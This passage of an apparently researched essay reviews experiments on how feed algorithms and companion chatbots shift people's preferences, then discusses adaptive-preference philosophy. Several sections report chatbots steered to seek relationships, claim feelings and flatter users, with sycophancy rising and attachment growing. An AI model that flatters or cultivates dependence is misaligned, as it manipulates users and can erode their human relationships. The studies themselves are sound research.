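Simulations can be built on any assumption about preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, for example, assumes rather than finds that the assistant influences its user's values. With real people, the best clue to a change in preferences is whether using a recommender changes what they choose without it.

The Spotify experiment offers some evidence on this. The two groups saw different podcasts only on the home screen, but people in the personalised group also streamed about 10% more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search and their own library. Those streams were 3.3% less varied than the other group's, while streams from the home screen were 17.7% less varied. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may have affected what people went looking for. A simpler possible explanation is that people who liked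 a recommended show may have had to go elsewhere in the app to hear more of it, because the row of suggestions disappeared once they had streamed or followed a podcast.

The differences between the groups shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that a short period of personalised suggestions doesn't have a lasting effect on what people seek out. Spotify gave the personalised row to everyone later that spring, which would have hidden some lasting differences, but most of the fading seems to have happened soon after the test. In the retention model, this favours the sceptics. But the evidence is limited, because many users probably acted on the row only once, whereas a smart speaker makes suggestions all day for years.

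There is good evidence that recommenders change the variety of what people consume, though the direction depends on the system and on what it replaces. The evidence that they narrow what people want is much weaker, and one result points the other way. Masood and colleagues asked people to rate the videos in a ten-minute TikTok session and compared each session with the person's viewing history. People rated videos slightly higher in sessions that differed more from what they had watched before. If months of personalised video had narrowed their tastes to match their feeds, they should have preferred sessions closer to their history. However, the sample was small and the researchers didn't assign the sessions at random.

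## Does switching off a feed algorithm undo its effect?

Recommender logs can't show what people would want without the recommender, but an experimenter can remove it and see whether they return to their earlier views. Researchers have done this mostly with social media feeds, because these have an obvious "off" setting, a chronological feed that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. An algorithmic feed selects and orders posts by predicted interest, and often includes accounts the user doesn't follow. The experiments measured political attitudes rather than tastes, but they are the most direct tests so far of whether people can undo an algorithm's influence by switching it off.

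### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run two experiments at once, without the company's involvement. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and asked which feed each person already used. They then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them a few dollars to stay on it. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 76% had started on the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% on the chronological one. The assignment switched the algorithm on for about half of the people who hadn't been using it, and off for about half of those who had. Around 85% said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the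 time.

By the end, the four groups answered as follows:

| Feed before | Feed during the experiment | Prioritised Republican issues | Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

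Switching the algorithm on moved people towards conservative positions. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 SD (between 0.04 and 0.21 SD, allowing for sampling error). Republicans and independents seem to account for most of it. People's party allegiance and their hostility towards the other party did not change.

Switching the algorithm off did not move people back. The effect on the same index was 0.017 SD in the conservative direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is fairly precise because three quarters of the sample had started on the algorithm. The published figures imply that any return towards liberal positions was probably smaller than 0.03 SD, about a quarter of the shift caused by switching the algorithm on. The difference between the two effects is also statistically significant.

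The table also shows that after seven weeks, people new to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along. If the two groups were otherwise alike, this would suggest that the shift levels off within weeks instead of growing for years. But they had chosen different feeds to begin with, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Accounts that stay followed

Gauthier and colleagues begin their explanation of the asymmetry with what the algorithm showed people. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21% in the chronological feed, while news outlets wrote 11% and 27% respectively.

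People who saw more activists began to follow some of them. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Because a chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, these people would have kept seeing conservative activists after turning the algorithm off. When Gauthier and colleagues checked this, the chronological feeds of people they had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Fewer than 600 participants across all the groups supplied feed data at the end, so the exact figure is uncertain.

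This persistence differs from the kind in the retention model because here the influences never stopped. A shift in a user's opinions might fade quickly on its own but last because the accounts she follows renew it every day, so the X result isn't evidence of a retention rate near 1. She could unfollow any of those accounts with a click or two, but changing the feed setting doesn't unfollow them. Similarly, if the woman with the smart speaker turned off its recommendations, she would still have any ambient playlists she had saved.

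Experiments that take people off a platform fit this explanation, since they remove both the algorithm and the accounts people follow. In a 2018 experiment cited by Gauthier and colleagues, leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, from 2020, fewer people reported voting for Trump, though the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The X experiment's evidence for the asymmetry is limited because it comes from comparing different people. Nobody had the algorithm switched from off to on and back to off. The chronological users had deliberately chosen not to use the default feed. They were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. Reweighting the sample to even out such differences didn't change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a trait they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control, might affect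 both which feed people choose and how they react to an algorithm.

Many of the chronological users had probably tried the algorithmic feed at some point, since they would have had to switch away from it. If its effects last indefinitely, these people should already have shifted, and the experiment should have found little further change. The change it did find may mean that the earlier influence had worn off. Or the algorithm may have begun to push in a new direction, since Elon Musk had bought the company less than a year earlier.

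### The 2020 election experiments

In the best-known attempt to switch off a feed algorithm, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. After three months, however, their political attitudes and level of polarisation had barely changed. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, which introduces an interview with Guess, suggests that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarisation.

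This experiment found no change when people's feed algorithm was switched off, but that alone doesn't rule out an earlier influence, because the participants had been using the algorithm before the experiment began. The result would be the same if the algorithm had never influenced them or if it had influenced them in a way that switching it off doesn't undo. On X, switching the algorithm off also had no effect, although switching it on did.

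The X experiment also doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had an effect, because X is a more political platform and its algorithm favoured one side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, which reports a companion experiment from 2020, found that only a small proportion of what Facebook users see is explicitly about politics or news.

The companion experiment's result is also harder to explain by people continuing to follow the same accounts. The experiment substantially reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources, including friends, pages and groups they were already connected to. If posts from those sources had been maintaining people's views, seeing fewer of them should have had some effect, but polarisation did not fall. Someone who thinks the algorithm influenced these users could answer that the reduction was only partial, or that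 their views had already become stable without reinforcement. Either might be true, but both go beyond what the X experiment found.

Another possibility is that removing the algorithm had effects that offset one another. For example, less incivility might make people warmer towards their opponents, while more untrustworthy political content might make them colder. A chronological feed also isn't a neutral baseline. When one person switches, everyone else still posts for an audience that algorithms select. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking may change what people write in the first place, an effect the 2020 experiment couldn't capture.

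### Changing what people see

Researchers can instead leave the recommender running and change the mix of content. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of the experiments, viewers began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from sets of four recommendations. A slanted recommender offered three videos in each set that took the same side as the one just watched, while a balanced recommender offered two.

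The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The liberal share of the videos conservatives chose, for instance, was 12 percentage points lower. But people's attitudes mostly did not change. The exceptions were two groups in the third experiment, which became more conservative by 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment tested sequences of increasingly extreme videos. Liu and colleagues conclude from all four experiments that short exposure has no substantial polarising effect.

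A lasting earlier influence can't easily explain this null result, because the researchers added slant rather than removing it. The limitation is the short exposure, which averaged 23 minutes. The first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on the scale, or 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations (SD) if people's answers had an SD of 0.25. A session that moved someone by 0.04 SD would probably have gone undetected, yet one such session a week, with a weekly retention of 0.95, would build towards 0.8 SD. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects of long exposure. Their results are evidence against the idea that YouTube radicalises large numbers of people in an evening, but provide little evidence about slow drift.

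Showing people fewer hostile political posts can change their attitudes within days. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users for a ten-day experiment before the 2024 election. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which picked out posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts far down some people's feeds and added extra ones to others'. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder.

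So people who already use an algorithmic feed can move back a little when part of its content disappears. This is compatible with the result on X, because the extension demoted hostile posts no matter who wrote them, while the chronological setting still shows posts from every account a person follows. The outcomes also differ, since Gauthier and colleagues found changes in policy views but not in hostility between the parties.

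In the experiment, one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its comparison group and the other saw only 23% more, but their feelings shifted by similar amounts. It may be easier to add an influence than to remove it. However, the margins of error are wide, and the extra posts all matched the participant's own politics, which could have made them more effective. Piccardi and colleagues took their final measurement the day after the experiment, so they don't know whether either shift lasted. By then, the effects on anger and sadness they had detected while people were scrolling were no longer significant.

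A much longer experiment produced an effect of similar size. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Some of the rankings promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from credible sources. On average, the alternative rankings lowered an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points out of 100.

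If such effects added up over time, six months should have had a much larger effect than one week. The comparison is rough because the rankings differed and the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Still, the effect looks more like one that levelled off early than one that kept growing. Stray and colleagues also think it had levelled off when they measured it, because users usually take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. They expect the effect to last as long as the new ranking stays in place.

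### Randomising people before they are exposed

To tell an influence that never existed from one that switching off doesn't undo, researchers need people who haven't yet used the algorithm. They could randomly assign newcomers to three groups, one that never gets the algorithm, one that keeps it throughout, and one that has it for a while and then loses it. Suppose that any influence the algorithm has is worth 0.12 SD, as on X. The final attitudes, relative to people who never had it, would be:

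| Group | If it has no influence | If switching off undoes the influence | If the influence persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0.12 SD | 0.12 SD |
| On, then off | 0 | 0 | 0.12 SD |

The 2020 chronological-feed experiment compared people like those in the bottom two rows. Their difference is zero both when the algorithm has no influence and when its influence persists. Adding the top row separates these cases, and also gives the share of the effect that survives:

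share remaining = (on, then off − never on) / (on throughout − never on)

Researchers could switch off the algorithm for a fourth group and also restore its original list of followed accounts. If that group's views returned to the baseline while the third group's didn't, the followed accounts would be the cause. If neither group's views returned, the change would be in the people themselves.

Such a trial would need to be large. Detecting a difference of 0.12 SD takes about 1,100 people in each group, and finding out whether half of it remains takes about 4,400. Recruiting them would be even harder, because most adults who want a social media account already have one, and newcomers bring habits from other platforms. New users also follow almost nobody, so their chronological feeds would be nearly empty.

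A company can avoid most of these problems by keeping a random group of existing users on the old feed when it introduces an algorithm. Twitter kept a similar group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a long-running experiment that kept a random set of accounts, nearly two million of them active daily, on a chronological feed without personalisation. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The study compared what appeared in people's feeds but did not measure their opinions. Surveying both groups, and then moving some of the algorithm's users to the chronological feed, would have filled in all three rows of the table.

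## Do companion chatbots change what people want from relationships?

A companion chatbot can take over part of what friends and family do. The woman with the smart speaker talks to hers every evening, and this could change her in several ways. It may lift her mood for an hour, or she may get into the habit of talking to it at nine o'clock. Her preferences may also change, so that she would rather tell the chatbot about a bad day than phone her brother, even when he is free to talk. Only this last change is preference drift, but it is easy to confuse with the others, since someone may use a chatbot every day out of habit or to cheer herself up without preferring it to other people.

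### Varying how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot behaved like a friend (the dose) and how many times people talked to it (the exposure). A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, gradually revealed more about "itself", and showed an interest in the user's life.

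To set the dose, the researchers used a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms in many successive layers before it picks the next word. Using about 16,000 examples that paired a warm, personal reply with a distant one, Kirk and colleagues trained a single list of numbers that makes warm replies more likely when added at one of the middle layers. They could then control the chatbot, a version of Meta's Llama, with one multiplier, λ (lambda):

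numbers passed to the next layer = the model's own numbers + λ × steering vector

The chatbot strongly sought a relationship at λ = 1, behaved as usual at λ = 0, and was cold and formal at λ = −1. Written instructions can also make a chatbot friendlier, but a user can undo them by asking it to act more like a tool. In simulated tests, such requests moved strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models with written instructions.

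The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Some of the trial's effects may therefore come from the chatbot agreeing more rather than being warmer.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparisons between the two studies are weaker than comparisons between chatbot versions.

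### Enjoying it less and missing it more

After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. They found the two equally helpful throughout.

Each Friday, participants also rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Their sadness was about 6 points higher with the friendly versions, and over the month it rose by about 2 points a week on average, slightly faster with the friendly versions. Kirk and colleagues see a split between wanting and liking, a distinction from addiction research, where people can crave something more while enjoying it less. Attachment also deepens in good friendships after the novelty has gone, but here people felt less understood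 as the weeks passed. Whether such an attachment is bad for someone depends partly on whether we should judge it by what she valued before it formed or by what she values afterward.

The evidence for this split isn't very strong. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid study that nearly all of them enjoyed. The faster rise with the friendly versions only just reached statistical significance.

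A question about how likely people were to seek AI companionship in the future came closer to measuring a preference. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a friendly version scored 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who had talked to a cold one, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Those who had discussed emotions scored 7.5 points higher than those who had discussed politics.

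In the other study, the chatbot's friendliness in a single conversation had no detectable effect on this wish a month later. The wish may build up over many conversations, or one conversation may raise it and the effect may then fade. The results are consistent with either explanation, because the month-long group answered on the day of their last conversation and the other group answered after weeks without one. If one friendly conversation had raised the wish by the full 5.8 points and 80% of the increase had survived each week, about 2.4 points would have been left after four weeks, which is too close to the researchers' estimate of 1.3 to rule out.

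A behavioural test allows a fairer comparison because both groups took it at the end of a session. The researchers told participants that the chatbot's servers would shut down, and let them finish or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye. 44% of participants said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, and the chatbot's friendliness affected the choice only after a month. This is some evidence that attachment grows with exposure, although people who complete a month-long study may be more polite or conscientious than people who turn up once.

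Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a friendliness level of λ = 0.5 and were lower with the friendliest version. The effect of repeated messages sometimes rises and falls in the same way. The researchers estimated that the median chatbot released in 2025 was at about 0.28, and that chatbots had been getting friendlier since 2023. A company that adjusted its chatbot to please users could therefore end up near the level that produces the most attachment without intending to.

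Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their own ratings rose or fell. About 45% came to like the chatbot more and miss it more, while 23% came to miss it more but like it less. The second figure probably overstates how many people were becoming dependent, because even slight changes counted and the sadness of the final week pushed the average up. The randomised comparison is more informative: for every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more came to miss the chatbot more but like it less. When the friendly version also discussed emotions and the cold one politics, there was one more such person for every 11.

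People felt slightly better right after talking to a friendly version, but this effect shrank over the month and did not measurably improve their lives. Compared with the cold versions, the friendly ones changed emotional health by 0.00 SD and social health (loneliness and connection to others) by 0.04 SD. The margins of error were about 0.05 SD, so a large benefit or harm to the average person over four weeks is unlikely.

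### Mood, habit and preference in other trials

Other researchers have randomised which kind of chatbot people use, or whether they use one. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games every day for three weeks.

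Two newer trials focused on personal advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had Americans hold twelve conversations over three weeks with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The trial had 1,364 participants, including a group that had no AI. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another knew the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

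The main measures in each trial were:

| Trial | Feelings | Habits | Preferences or wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Mood, loneliness, sadness at stopping | None, since the researchers set the amount of use | Likelihood of seeking AI companionship |
| Fang and colleagues | Loneliness | Daily minutes of use, contact with people | Felt need for the chatbot |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Loneliness | Use after the study ended | Wish for company |
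| Ibrahim and colleagues | Satisfaction with social contact | Time with other people | Asking AI or close others for advice |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Closeness to the chatbot | None outside the study | Comfort asking AI or people for advice |

Loneliness fell slightly during the MIT and OpenAI trial, as did contact with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Guingrich and Graziano, who had a comparison group, found no effect on loneliness or social health.

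Heavier users in the MIT and OpenAI trial ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but they chose how much to use it, and loneliness may have led them to use it more. People spent longest with the more expressive voice, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. When the analysis adjusted for usage time, people who used this voice were less dependent than those who typed. That adjustment could bias the comparison because the voice itself affected usage time, but the result doesn't support the idea that a more humanlike chatbot always creates more dependence.

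There is little sign of strong habits either. Average use in that trial stayed at about five minutes a day, so most people did what the researchers had asked and not much more. Four weeks after the Replika trial, 22% of follow-up survey respondents in the chatbot group had kept using it, while 62% in the word-game group had kept playing the games.

Preferences shifted more, though not always towards AI. After one and two weeks, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to than the word-game players did, by almost half a point on a five-point scale. The difference was gone by the end of the third week. Talking to a chatbot may remind people of what they miss, or it may leave them unsatisfied. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and Ramos, 2025), a five-week study which Guingrich and Graziano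 describe, found that people whom researchers had encouraged to use AI socially came to like spending time with others more. They were also more comfortable seeking personal help from AI, so a person's wish for AI support can grow without reducing their wish for human company.

Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to measuring whether people prefer to confide in an AI or in other people. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their AI and to close friends or family. They still leaned towards friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one, an effect of 0.19 SD. The difference appeared early and then held steady, which looks more like a plateau than continuing accumulation. Participants did feel increasingly understood by the AI, although it had no memory of earlier conversations.

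The sycophantic AI also made people less satisfied with their social lives. Their satisfaction averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent about as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think that an AI that understands people without any effort on their part leads them to expect more of their friends. If so, the woman could see her brother as often as before but want him to understand her as quickly as the chatbot does.

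A simpler explanation is that the AI had taken people's side in quarrels and turned them against the other person. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with another 1,099 people and found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more. This is evidence that a single evening's chat would not turn the woman against her brother, but it doesn't show what a year of such chats would do.

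Repeated exposure mattered more than personal information in the DeepMind trial. Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it more competent and useful. These ratings rose at about the same rate in all three groups. Participants also came to find it more acceptable for people to seek care and friendship from chatbots. Kirk and colleagues had also found that memory made little difference to attachment or enjoyment. A company could therefore switch off its chatbot's memory and leave most of these changes in place.

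The chatbot's access to personal information did affect how comfortable people were asking others for advice. Over five days, people whose chatbot had no information about them, or remembered only their conversations, became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts. People whose chatbot had read their questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that drawing on a file of data makes a chatbot seem more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. However, the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the topic changed every day, which may explain some of the change over time.

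### Two weeks without AI

In most of these trials, researchers gave people a chatbot to use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, some for fourteen days and the rest for one. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from other devices. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so they were not mainly companion users.

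Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The fourteen-day group also saw people in person more often, by 0.18 SD, and felt more supported. Their mood and wider wellbeing did not change detectably. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked an AI. The fall in loneliness was larger among people who had had an account for longer, but not among those who used it more each day.

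Two weeks after participants could use AI again, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD. This doesn't mean the benefit had grown, because the later figure comes from a different analysis of the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey.

In this experiment, removing the system had an effect within two weeks, whereas in the experiment on X, switching off the algorithm did not change people's political views. But everyone in this experiment had already used AI, so it can't show how much of any earlier effect the break undid. It would also be wrong to conclude that AI's effects simply reverse when people stop using it, because loneliness did not return when they started again.

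One possible reason is that people kept up the contacts they made during the break, much as X users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. This is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues did not ask about social contact at the follow-up. Another possible reason is that people kept using AI less. They reported doing so, but about half of the original participants shared their ChatGPT records, and these showed no significant difference between the groups.

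Even a complete reversal of loneliness wouldn't show that people's preferences had reversed. People asked friends for help during the break because the extension had blocked ChatGPT. If they went back to it as soon as they could, as the records suggest many did, they may have preferred it all along. Zhao and colleagues measured feelings and behaviour but not whether people would now rather ask a friend.

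The experiment has other weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those in the fourteen-day group could earn an $80 bonus for giving up AI, compared with less than $6 in the one-day group. Perhaps as a result, 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the survey at the end of the break, but only 74% of the one-day group did. Adjusting for the dropouts gave similar results. The researchers also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of the most attached users.

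### Paid weeks and years of chosen use

Many people who talk to chatbots for company say it helps. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that user reviews of companion apps suggest the same, and that in an experiment the apps relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person did. These findings are compatible with the lack of improvement over several weeks if the relief fades between conversations, as the lift in mood did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Someone who feels less lonely for an hour every evening still benefits, even if the relief is gone by morning.

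Both defenders and critics of companion chatbots can object that a few weeks of paid conversations are a poor guide to years of voluntary use. Paid participants keep talking to a chatbot they would otherwise delete, so a trial may exaggerate its effect on ordinary people. But a trial may also miss the people most affected. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed over three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. A random sample of adults will include few such users, and five minutes a day in a trial is far less than some of them choose.

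Studies of people who choose to use chatbots cover longer periods but are worse at identifying causes. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. About a quarter of those had stopped using it. People for whom the chatbot had been a bigger part of daily life at the start were more likely to keep using it, and they used chatbots more for companionship a year later, even after accounting for their initial use. A self-reinforcing preference could produce this pattern, but so could a lasting trait such as shyness.

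The more engaged users also spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, social contact and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which changed first.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year to find out whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected.

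Researchers could combine the strengths of both approaches by recruiting people who already use a companion app by choice and randomly assigning some of them to a long break. To detect a change in preferences, they would need to wait until everyone could use the app again and then ask each person whom they would rather talk to about a bad day.

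## Which self should judge the change?

If the woman with the smart speaker had seen in January what her life would be like in December, she would have turned it down, because she loved folk music and was fond of her brother. By December she likes the ambient music, prefers her chatbot's company to his, and wouldn't want to go back. Both verdicts are sincere, so anyone who says the year harmed her, or that it didn't, has to decide which verdict counts.

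Asking her again in December won't settle the question, since the systems may have produced the approval she gives then. She may also misremember what she wanted in January.

### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before recommenders existed. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter of his 1983 book of the same name, Jon Elster starts from the fable of a hungry fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to the available options. He uses it to criticize the kind of utilitarianism that judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. That view implies that keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster adds that if preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy people, so we couldn't use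 their satisfaction to choose one.

Adaptation in Elster's sense happens without the person noticing. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes it as a reaction to the cognitive dissonance of wanting something unattainable.

Martha Nussbaum's answer was to stop relying on preferences alone. She listed ten things that every person should have a real opportunity to do or be, including to be healthy, to form attachments and to play. A villager who doesn't mind dirty water because she has never known anything else still lacks something on the list. Influencing her preferences can't change that verdict, which is a great strength of the approach. But the list is too coarse to judge most of the changes in the woman's year, since folk and ambient music are both forms of play. It would apply if she ended the year with no close relationships.

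Serene Khader (2011) also appeals to flourishing but gives the person more of a say. She worries about a preference if it conflicts with basic flourishing, formed in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person thought it over in better conditions. She thinks outsiders who suspect such a preference should talk to the person before they try to change anything. The third condition is useful for judging drift because someone could partly check it, for instance by seeing whether the woman still prefers her chatbot after a few weeks of good company.

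Donald Bruckner goes further and defends many adapted preferences as fully rational and worth satisfying, provided the person endorses them on reflection. A fox that simply lost its taste for grapes would be making no mistake, unlike one that believes something false about how they taste. Critics reply that people who keep their hopes very low to avoid disappointment waste their lives, however content they are. Bruckner rejects this, but his view relies heavily on the person's own appraisal, which a year of AI suggestions may also have changed.

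### When there are more grapes than anyone can eat

The fox has too few options, but the woman can choose from millions of tracks, and losing access to folk isn't what changed her taste. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) cites Elster's observation that people with sour grapes usually lower their opinion of what they can't have. AI systems seem more likely to raise people's opinion of whatever is easiest to get, such as the track already playing or the chatbot that answers at midnight.

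Her options can still shrink in practice. Even with millions of songs available, she is unlikely to hear a genre that the speaker has stopped offering unless she thinks to ask for it. People are also less reliably available than songs. If she hardly phones her brother for a year, he may stop picking up, and her opinion that he isn't worth the trouble would then be much like the fox's low opinion of the grapes he couldn't reach.

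Elster's objection to relying on want satisfaction applies whenever one process supplies both an option and the liking for it, even if options aren't scarce. So for AI, the idea of adaptive preferences is a good warning about satisfaction scores but a weaker explanation of why people change.

### The earlier self

The best argument for letting the January self judge is that the influence hasn't yet affected her. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) retells a story by Derek Parfit that shows how much this can matter. A young Russian count who is a socialist signs a document that will give the land he inherits to the peasants who farm it. Only his wife can cancel the document. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later, he asks. People can normally release others from promises made to them,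 but Parfit thinks she should still refuse, because the older man is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the one who received the promise.

The story shows that a later self can't always overrule an earlier one, but it supports the earlier self only in special circumstances. The count foresaw the change, said that his later wishes should be ignored, and took steps to make sure they would be. The woman did nothing like this in January. If she had asked the speaker to keep playing folk even if she seemed to lose interest, a company that ignored her request would be much harder to defend.

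An earlier self can also be badly informed. L. A. Paul writes about experiences that change people, which she calls transformative. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. People can't fully know what having a child is like before they have one, so a decision not to have one is partly a guess. If the earlier self's judgment always prevailed, a change in preferences could never count as learning that one had been wrong about what one wanted.

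An assistant that deferred to the earlier self might also hide its own mistakes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models people as using an assistant more when its picture of their values is close to their current values. A user can therefore keep relying on an assistant that closely agrees with her, even as her values and its picture of them become less suited to her circumstances. The researchers call this a trust trap.

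### The later self

Paul's point seems to favour the December self, who has lived both ways and has to live with the result. Thaler and Sunstein, whose work on nudges inspired the per-interaction test, also proposed a similar test, based on whether people would judge themselves better off after the nudge if they had all the relevant information and no biases. The test is hypothetical, so nobody has to ask them.

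Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that this test fails when the nudge changes what people value. Pettigrew (2021) gives an extreme example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man into adopting a child, though he firmly doesn't want to. He comes to love the child so much that when he learns about the methods, he is glad the government used them. The nudge passes the test, but almost nobody would call it acceptable. The later self's approval is weak evidence whenever the influence could have produced approval of almost any outcome.

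An obvious fix is to require approval both before and after the change, which would block the adoption because the man opposed it at first. But *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) shows that a change can win approval at both times and still leave someone worse off. Suppose a woman values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If she adopts, she will come to value them at 12 and 8. She prefers parenthood both before and after, but she would have exchanged a life she values at 120 for one she values at 12.

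Similarly, someone might want to use a companion chatbot at the start and prefer it to other company a year later, but only because she now enjoys all company less. Kirk and colleagues' participants showed a very mild version of this when they found the friendly chatbots less engaging over time but missed them more. A survey of only which option people prefer would not show that they now enjoy both options less.

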